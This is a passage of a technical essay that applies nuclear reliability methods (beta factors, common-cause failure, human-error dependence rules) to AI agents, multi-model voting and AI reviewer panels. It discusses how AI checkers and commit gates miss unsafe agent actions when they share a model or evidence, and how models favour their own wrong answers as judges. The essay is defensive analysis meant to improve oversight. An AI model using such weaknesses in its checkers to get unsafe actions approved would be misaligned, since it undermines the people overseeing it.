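Li's test on the intrusion pipeline showed no effect of sharing a model, which seems to conflict with the Mistral result. The difference could arise because the models shared training examples, or because some inputs were so hard that any model would fail on them at both stages. In the handoff experiment, by contrast, an agent had to work with the other's output, and a model may be especially likely to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

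*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides evidence for that last explanation. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers significantly more often than other models' wrong answers, after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

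Changing the vendor seems to matter much less than changing the model. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, restricting nine-judge panels to one model per family improved them slightly on two datasets and hardly at all on a third. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. An auditor from the other family shared just as many errors with the judge as one from the same family. A second stage helped most when the two models' errors differed most, which happened when a model reluctant to give a verdict was paired with a decisive one. This comparison covered only six arrangements.

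Hossain and colleagues suggest that AI judges make the same mistakes because their developers train and evaluate them in similar ways. They found even stronger dependence between the errors of the most accurate judges. For generated code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports the opposite, that failures are less correlated among stronger models. The tasks are too different to say which pattern is more general.

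A different model can help with some errors and not others. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong reviewer from another model found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for a fresh reviewer on the original model. On code, the original model did slightly better overall. The other model found a few more errors, but more of its complaints were wrong.

### When 67 models are all wrong

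The largest measurement of joint failure is in Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (June 2026). Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A system that chooses one of these models' answers, by voting or any other method, can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems.

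Chen uses β for this all-wrong rate, which corresponds to *c* plus any cases in which all the models fail by coincidence. It differs from the beta factor, which is the share of *one* model's failures that have a shared cause. If a typical model failed on 20% of the problems and all 17 joint failures had a shared cause, the beta factor would be about 0.26.

The correlations between pairs of models would not have revealed how often all 67 fail together. Chen fitted a model with one hidden influence to those correlations, and it predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. A version that used each pair's separate correlation predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures, but both predictions fall below its plausible range of 3.0% to 8.1%. This is consistent with a cause that makes every model fail at once, which pairwise correlations can't represent.

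The format of the questions also affects how often all models fail together. All models failed on 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions when they had to write their own answers. They all failed on far fewer when the questions were multiple choice, probably because at least one of 67 models is almost certain to pick the right option by luck. Errors in the answer key may also account for some of the joint failures. Grading is another shared cause, and an early version of Chen's grading program was off by 26 percentage points on one model's accuracy.

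A system can easily fall short of the ceiling, because it has to know which model to trust. On a harder benchmark, the best of 15 models answered 85% of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%, so a perfect method of choosing between them could have gained 12 percentage points. On an easier mix of questions, where the possible gain was 4.4 points, Chen trained several programs to pick the right model for each question, and they gained almost nothing. A language model given the same job always chose the model that was best overall.

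### A beta factor for AI reviewers

Ghanem and Al-Bander have turned one of these measurements into a beta factor. They start from the panel of nine judges, which came from seven model families and was worth about two independent votes. By the formula for the effective number, this implies a correlation of about 0.44. They then assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and look for the shared cause that would produce that correlation:

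*ρ* = *c*(1 − *q*)/*p*.

The solution is *c* ≈ 0.046, so β is about 0.46. Nearly half of these reviewers' misses would therefore have a shared cause, even though most of the reviewers came from different families. The expected range of β for diverse programmable electronics in the standard IEC 61508 is 0.005 to 0.05.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed 10% miss rate. When errors are rare, *q* is close to zero, so β is close to *ρ*. At a miss rate of 30%, β would be 0.53. Using the panel's measured correlation of 0.391 instead of the rounded value gives a β of 0.42.

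The result depends on the model's usual assumption that a shared cause defeats every reviewer or none. If hard inputs only made each reviewer likely to fail, larger panels would keep catching more faults, so Ghanem and Al-Bander describe 0.046 as the largest floor consistent with the data. They also note that the nine judges were evaluating generated text, not auditing an agent. The 0.46 figure is best read as a rough sign that engineers shouldn't use a value from the usual range when modeling a panel of AI reviewers.

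### The claim that a correlation of 0.99 is harmless

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a correlation of 0.4 would be no obstacle. The system it describes splits a task into small actions, has several models carry out each one and takes the majority answer. The goal is to meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 errors per million. The paper states that eleven agents with a 5% error rate can do this even if their errors have a correlation as high as about 0.99.

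The claim rests on a simple model of dependence. With probability *ρ*, all the agents share a single outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise they act independently. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same model in their theory of voting. Write *I* for the probability that an independent vote fails. Then

P(vote fails) = (1 − *ρ*)*I* + *ρp*.

Let *T* be the target, 3.4 in a million. Requiring the vote to fail no more often than *T* and solving for *ρ* gives

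*ρ* ≤ (*T* − *I*)/(*p* − *I*).

Patel and colleagues put *p* − *T* in the numerator, where *T* − *I* should be. Since *T* and *I* are tiny compared with *p*, the resulting fraction is always close to 1. In their example it is slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

With the correct numerator, the tolerable correlation is negative. Eleven independent agents with a 5% error rate would produce 5.8 wrong votes per million, so they miss the target even without correlation. This is consistent with the same paper's result that a 5% error rate requires 13 agents. Thirteen independent agents would produce about 1.0 wrong vote per million, and the largest tolerable correlation for 13 agents is 0.00005.

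The paper's own measurements are far above that, with a correlation of 0.42 for one model, 0.18 when the sampling settings vary and about 0.08 across model families. Even at 0.08, the formula gives 0.08 × 0.05, or about 4,000 wrong votes per million. That would be about a twelfth of a single agent's error rate but more than a thousand times the target. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a vote can't correct errors caused by a bias all the agents share.

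Their formula isn't an upper bound either, although they present it as one. If three agents each fail in 5% of cases, and each pair fails together in 1.67% of cases but all three never do, the correlation between any two is 0.298, the value Li measured between two stages. The formula gives a 2% failure rate for the majority vote, but the actual rate is 3 × 1.67%, or 5%, the same as for a single agent.

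### Changing what is shared

In the retry example, going from three attempts to a hundred lowers the failure rate from 21% to 20%. Halving the shared cause and keeping three attempts lowers it to 11%. Under these models, reducing what the attempts, voters or checkers have in common is therefore a better use of effort than adding more copies, even when copies are easy to add.

The task description can be a shared cause. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the radar experiment with 48 agent-written programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

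A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs and a majority vote of three on an average of 131, but 11,844 of the 17,296 possible sets of three never failed. The other 5,452 must have failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, nearly all of the 429. So a vote either avoided the main shared failures completely or gave almost no protection against them, depending on which programs were in it.

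*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that models given an ambiguous instruction may agree because they all read it the same way, in which case their agreement confirms nothing. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a case from a satellite catalogue in which two programs, written in different languages with different data structures, agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one of them more than four times too high, because both programs used the same list of status codes and the list contained a misreading of the source. Someone then corrected the list from the documentation but misread two more codes, and the new checks missed these errors too. Only a line-by-line reading of the source's definitions revealed them.

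Evidence is another thing that checkers often share. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had agents propose actions such as changing a database's structure, often on the basis of data that had gone out of date. Two checks had to approve each action. The first always used the same model and the same source of data as the agent's original reading, while the second varied. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that both checks approved:

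| Second check | Same source of data | Separate source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

A single check approved 75.0% of the unsafe actions, and repeating it with the same model and data caught almost no more of them. Changing the source of data helped nearly four times as much as changing the model.

Zheng and colleagues built outdated data into their scenarios, so this ranking holds where bad data is the main shared cause. The advantage of separate data did not reappear in a test on financial documents. The different model with separate data also rejected 63% of the *safe* actions when used alone. Both checking models were small, with about four billion parameters each.

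*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* suggests counting how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers to get an action approved, much as an engineer looks for the smallest minimal cut set. If an action needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of them read the same outdated report, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers doesn't help if the action still needs only three approvals, because the same three can approve it. It helps to give the reviewers separate evidence, even if they all run on one model. However, the count includes only the faults that somebody thought to list.

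A checker can also use a different method. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that people and AI models often struggle with different test cases, so combining programs from both works well. Raising the randomness of the AI's output made the AI programs differ more from one another, but did not improve the results of combining them with human programs.

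For some conditions, the best checker is a database rule. Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the data changes between the last check and the action. Reviewers can't catch this, however varied they are, because their evidence was correct when they read it. A database rule that tested every condition at the moment of the write let no unsafe action through in 216 trials. Such a rule doesn't share the agent's model or its outdated data, but it enforces only the conditions that somebody has written down. If the shop's developers misread the complaint and then wrote a rule for the monthly summary, the rule would approve the wrong fix every time. At least one check should therefore go back to the user who complained.

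## Engineering assumptions that AI runs violate

Engineers developed the formulas for chains, retries and checkers to analyze machinery. A pump is a separate object, it stays broken until somebody repairs it, and other plants have decades of failure records for similar pumps. An agent's steps differ in all three ways. Some of these differences are easy to correct for, but correcting for others requires data that nobody has collected.

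### Where one step ends and the next begins

Researchers divide runs in different ways. *Failure as a Process* (2026) defines a step as one turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) divided each task into three to six subtasks. For one bug that caused too many database queries, the subtasks were finding the cause, fixing it, keeping the data intact and passing the tests.

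Counting stages instead of steps as the components changes *p*, *n* and β. In the 20-step bug fix, with 5% of steps wrong and β = 0.5, a shared cause makes every step wrong in 2.5% of runs, and each step has a 2.56% chance of an independent error. Suppose the steps are grouped into five stages of four, and a stage fails if any of its steps is wrong. A stage then succeeds with probability 0.975 × 0.9744⁴, or 0.879, so it fails 12.1% of the time. The shared cause accounts for 0.025/0.121 of those failures, so β falls from 0.5 to about 0.21.

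| | 20 steps | 5 stages | Whole run as one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of each part (*p*) | 0.050 | 0.121 | 0.420 |
| Beta factor (β) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Chance of the shared cause (*c*) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Success by the product rule | 0.358 | 0.524 | 0.580 |
| Success by the shared-cause formula | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The agent behaves identically in all three columns. The product rule becomes more accurate as the parts get larger because it ignores only the dependence *between* parts, and larger parts contain more of the dependence within them. A developer who measured β = 0.5 on single steps and applied it to the five stages would calculate a success rate of 67% instead of 58%.

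The best fix is to divide the task into stages before counting any errors, and to estimate *p* and β from that same division. Reporting *c* also helps, since it doesn't depend on the division as long as the shared cause spoils at least one step in every stage. It is easier to agree on where a stage ends when it ends with something checkable, such as a reproduced bug or a passing test.

The number of steps can also be a result of errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. With a 5% error rate per step, the product rule gives a 36% chance of success for 20 steps and 1.7% for 80, but many of the extra 60 steps are attempts to fix earlier failures. Few of the actions in a run may matter, too. The agent that renamed its own account took 98 actions, but only two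 changed anything outside the agent.

### When an error can be repaired

The chain formula treats the first wrong step as the end of the run's chances. Suppose instead that each step introduces an error with probability *q*, and that the agent repairs each error with probability *r* before it does lasting harm. If the repairs are independent, then

P(run succeeds) = (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

With a per-step error probability of *q* = 0.05 and 20 steps, the probability of success rises from 36% without repairs to 60% when the agent repairs half of its errors, and to 90% when it repairs nine out of ten.

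A single *r* is misleading if some kinds of error are much harder to repair than others. Write *r*ₛ for the chance of repairing a slip and *r*ₘ for the chance of repairing a misread goal. The shared-cause formula becomes

P(run succeeds) = (1 − *c*(1 − *r*ₘ)) × (1 − *q*(1 − *r*ₛ))ⁿ.

The table uses the same *c* of 0.025 and *q* of 0.0256 as before:

| Slips repaired | Misreadings repaired | Run succeeds | Failed runs with an unrepaired misreading |
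|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 58.0% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% | 75.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% | 92.6% | 34% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.8% | 5% |

As an agent gets better at repairing slips, misread goals make up more of its remaining failures, even though they are no more frequent.

An agent needs some sign that it has made an error before it can repair it. A misread goal often leaves no contradiction in the log, so *r*ₘ can be close to zero. The chance of repair is higher if an existing test has the correct date, or if the user can answer a question before the agent hands in the fix.

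Agents do not always act on signs of an error. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures cannot serve as estimates of *r*, because the sample includes only failed runs, and runs in which an agent did use the evidence may have succeeded.

*ReflectPO* (2026) directly measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, repaired its own errors on multi-turn tasks with tools. According to an AI judge, the model later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps. It repaired every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. If repairs were independent, it would repair both errors in a two-error run only 3.5% of the time. So either most of these runs had a single error, or the repairs were concentrated in certain runs, which would violate the formula's assumption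 of independence. Recovery rates for larger agents also varied widely between kinds of task.

Success also depends on when an agent can recover from an error. Suppose an agent on track has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step, and an agent off track has a 30% chance of getting back at every later step. The chance of being on track then settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%, and is practically the same after 20 steps as after 200. In the earlier formula, the chance of success instead keeps falling as the task gets longer, unless the agent repairs every error.

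Real runs probably lie between these extremes, because some errors become permanent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) represents this with an absorbing Markov chain. The chain has several working states and two end states, success and fatal failure. A run moves from each working state to the others with some probability, and it never leaves an end state. An analyst estimates these probabilities from recorded runs and uses them to calculate how often the agent succeeds. But a run in which the agent misread the goal can look the same in the log as one in which it didn't. According to the paper, the fitted chain is not meant to recover every hidden state.

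Repairs can also cause damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent may repeat an action, such as a payment, after a rollback. A developer who restores an agent's memory should therefore also check what the agent has already changed elsewhere.

### Shared causes that start late or get noticed

The beta-factor model doesn't account for a shared cause that begins partway through a run, or for the chance that someone notices it. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) gives a worked example of noticing. A technician checks three calibration settings with the same test equipment, and sets the equipment up wrongly 1% of the time. When the setup is wrong, the first setting appears to be off, and the technician adjusts it. When the second also appears to be off, the technician becomes suspicious 90% of the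 time and rechecks the equipment. A technician who is not suspicious by then will adjust the third as well. The probability that all three settings end up wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If nobody could notice the faulty setup, it would be 0.01.

They then separate small errors from large ones. If half of the setup errors are large, and a large error raises suspicion 90% of the time at the first setting and 99% at the second, the probability falls to about 0.0005. These numbers are based on judgement rather than measurement, but they show why the size of a misreading matters. An agent that changes every monthly total will probably run into a contradiction sooner than one that moves a few orders.

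One assumption is that a technician who doesn't become suspicious at the second setting won't become suspicious at the third. Without it, the chance of noticing the error would grow with each setting. Suppose an agent misreads its task, and the run contains 15 clues to the mistake, each of which the agent has a 5% chance of acting on. If the clues are independent, the agent notices the misreading 54% of the time. If ignoring the first clue means ignoring them all, it notices only 5% of the time.

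Shock models, such as the binomial failure rate model, can handle some of these complications. An analyst can treat a misunderstanding as a shock that may begin at any step and has a separate chance of causing each later step to fail. To model the discovery of the misunderstanding, the analyst needs another rule that ends the shock's effect.

An ordinary fault tree ignores the order of events, but a dynamic fault tree can have a gate whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a set order. Suppose the agent writes a test at step 8 of a 20-step task, and a misunderstanding is equally likely to begin at any step, for instance because the agent drops a condition when condensing its notes. If the misunderstanding begins by step 8, the test contains it too. If it begins later, a correct test already exists and can expose it. The test would miss 40% of the misunderstandings.

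These models need more numbers than the beta-factor model does, including when a cause begins, which steps it can affect and how often the agent notices it. For agents, most of these numbers would be guesses, and fitting a wrong model of dependence can make a bound less trustworthy as the data grow. One spoiled step is enough to make a chain fail, so it doesn't matter how late the cause begins if the developer only wants to know how often whole runs succeed and nobody can notice the cause midway. The added detail is useful mainly for deciding where to put a check.

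### Why β does not carry over to the next agent

An engineer can use a published beta factor for a new pump because the new pump resembles the old ones. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes how analysts judge that resemblance. They pool failure data from components similar enough to have the same reliability, so emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers share one set of records. A backup generator that differs enough from them has its own records and usually belongs to a separate common-cause group.

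NRC staff hesitate to extend the estimates to generators at neighbouring reactors, even with 15 years of recent events. The database records common-cause events separately for each reactor, so applying the same parameters across two reactors may overestimate how strongly their generators' failures are linked.

An agent's β can change within a week. Suppose that a quarter of the shop's complaints are ambiguous and the agent misreads a tenth of those. This gives the familiar *c* of 0.025. The table shows four changes, each starting from that case:

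| Change | Shared cause (*c*) | Independent error (*q*) | β | Run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0250 | 0.0256 | 0.50 | 58.0% |
| Only 5% of complaints are ambiguous | 0.0050 | 0.0256 | 0.16 | 59.2% |
| Half of complaints are ambiguous | 0.0500 | 0.0256 | 0.67 | 56.5% |
| A better prompt halves misreadings | 0.0125 | 0.0256 | 0.33 | 58.7% |
| A new model halves slips | 0.0250 | 0.0128 | 0.67 | 75.3% |

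β is 0.67 at both the highest and the lowest success rates, so a developer who knows only β can't tell whether the agent has improved.

It is safer to estimate *c* and *q* separately for each type of task and weight them by how often each type occurs. If the task mix changes, only the weights need updating. A change of model or prompt requires new measurements, though the old estimates can be a starting point.

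### What a record of agent failures would need

No public database supplies such measurements for agents. The closest template for one is the episode record that Wang, Wen and colleagues applied to failed runs. Its 38 fields cover where a fault began, how later steps reused it, when the failure became visible, whether anyone detected it, and what the response achieved. Each causal link is labelled as observed, supported by an intervention, or only hypothesised.

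A database for estimating *c* and *q* would also have to include successful runs, because analysts cannot calculate how often agents fail from failures alone. It would have to divide each run into steps and record which steps remained correct despite the shared cause. Repeated attempts at the same task should carry a common label, so that analysts can count how often they fail together.

Each entry should identify the type of task and the versions of the model, prompt, tools, surrounding software and grading tests. It should allow more than one cause per failure, since requiring a single cause has already created problems in the nuclear database. It should also have a separate field for faults outside the agents, such as a content filter that stops the controlling agent. Using a text search, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that this had happened in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, and that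 the human labelers had mostly blamed a different agent.

Collecting enough runs is feasible. If 25 of 1,000 runs contained a misread goal, the 95% interval for *c* would be about 1.6% to 3.7%. Agents can complete 1,000 runs far faster than power plants accumulate a comparable number of shared failures. The main expense is having people judge the runs, and the results may become outdated when the next model is released.

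### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers object to assigning any failure probability to software, because a program doesn't wear out at an unpredictable time as a bearing does. Its faults are systematic, meaning that they are present from the time someone introduces them and the same conditions trigger them every time. These engineers therefore consider careful development a better defence than an estimated failure rate. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, note that the standard IEC 61508 favours qualitative methods for avoiding or controlling software failures.

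The usual reply is that chance enters through the inputs. Suppose the shop's program mishandles every order placed in the last hour of a month, and one order in 700 arrives then. The program is predictable, but a randomly chosen order still has a 1 in 700 chance of failing. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. A failure probability describes a program together with its use, so the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. Language models add a second source of chance, because they usually generate text partly at random and may answer the same request differently each time.

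This reply is convincing as long as the profile stays stable. It is weaker when people start using the agent for new purposes, and it fails when someone deliberately searches for inputs that break the agent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raises the related objection that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail. This is a serious problem for a fault tree, which omits any event nobody thought of. It matters less for a plain count of failed runs, which includes failures of every kind.

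Shorthill and colleagues accepted that software failures can have probabilities and tried to estimate them for digital control equipment in nuclear plants, where failure records were scarce. They held that a software failure needs both a hidden defect and a trigger, so identical programs fail together when they receive the same trigger. They adapted a 2012 version of the beta-factor model that handles one kind of partial shared cause by letting a component belong to several groups, each with its own beta factor.

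The example is a reactor trip system with eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, and each division has its own sensors. Scores for factors such as software diversity, input similarity and testing gave a beta factor of 0.429 for all eight processors and 0.568 for each pair in a division. Together these account for 99.7% of a processor's software failures, so a software failure would almost never affect one processor alone.

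The scores involve a good deal of judgement. Shorthill and colleagues chose the weights themselves and had no failure data to check them against. It also seems odd that, for another set of processors running the same software on the same inputs, the method attributes 43% of software failures to a single processor failing alone. If a defect and a trigger are enough to cause a failure, nearly all of those failures should be shared.

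Later work relies more on test results. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) define reliability as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile. They assume that tasks are independent, which is reasonable when each one starts in a fresh session, but acknowledge that an agent's memory and tool use break this assumption. They suggest treating a whole dependent sequence as one trial, as nuclear engineers do with a series of sensor readings. This avoids the problem of step boundaries, but it does not show which steps fail, and separate runs must still not share a memory.

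A textbook formula shows how dependence can return even among otherwise independent trials. Suppose an agent has completed 100 out of 100 test tasks, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The estimated success rate is 101/102, or 99.0%. Raising that to the 100th power gives a 37% chance that the next 100 tasks all succeed. The correct figure is 101/201, or about 50%. The future tasks all depend on the same unknown success rate, so each success makes the next one more likely. Uncertainty about an agent's ability therefore affects the calculation in the same way as a shared cause.

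### Rules for consecutive human actions

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate how often people go wrong while performing one action after another, which is closer to an agent's run than a pair of pumps is. Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence between an action and the one before it. Let *p* be the chance that an action fails when considered alone. If the previous action failed, the chance becomes

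P(failure after a failure) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*,

where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. If the previous action succeeded, the chance is (1 − *a*)*p*. For *p* = 0.05 the rules give:

| Dependence | Formula after a failure | After a failure | After a success | 20 steps all right | Three attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.358 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.0975 | 0.0475 | 0.377 | 0.0005 |
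| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.186 | 0.043 | 0.413 | 0.0017 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.587 | 0.0138 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.05 |

When every action has the same *p*, the rules keep the overall failure rate at *p*, and *a* is the correlation between neighbouring actions. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts who hesitate between two levels to choose the higher one. This is cautious for a redundant set but, as they point out, gives the more optimistic answer for a chain. For a 20-step run, the lower level therefore gives the more cautious estimate.

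Their example of a person checking a tax return applies well to agents. Someone who re-adds a column in the same way will probably repeat an error, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, and waiting a day makes the second sum practically independent of the first. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably read it the same way the next day, so dependence stays high or complete. Similarly, a fresh attempt may remove an agent's slips without changing how it reads the complaint.

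The handbook does not separate common causes from cascades. Swain and Guttmann saw little use in the distinction for people, since one error usually affects the next through the person's state of mind. The distinction is more useful for agents, because common causes and cascades require different fixes.

The values of *a* have little evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann chose them to give believable results and called them interim, but analysts have used them for more than four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, estimated *a* from student operators on a reactor simulator. If the first action failed *w* times and both failed *m* times, then

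*a* = (*m*/*w* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Six of the eight are based on a single joint failure, and Yang and Park took *p* from another method instead of measuring it. These preliminary results suggest that one level of dependence cannot describe a whole procedure.

No published study appears to have tested these rules on AI agents, but the recorded error rates allow a rough comparison, since *a* is the error rate after a wrong step minus the rate after a right one. It is 0.37 for the software runs, between moderate and high dependence, and 0.53 for the terminal runs, slightly above high dependence.

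The fit is worse for whole runs. The handbook's rules account for only the immediately preceding action, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann acknowledge is not entirely valid. In the recorded runs, a model with that restriction predicted far fewer error-free runs than actually occurred. The rules also work badly when an agent misreads its goal. If the agent happens to take one correct step, such as opening the right file, the rules lower the predicted chance of an error on the next step, even though the agent still misunderstands the goal.

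A newer model that NRC published in 2021 may suit agents better. An analyst identifies how the first failure changes the conditions for later actions, instead of assigning a level of dependence to two neighbouring actions. For the bug fix, the analyst would have to state whether the error left a wrong file name in the notes or a wrong idea of what the user wanted, and which later steps relied on it.
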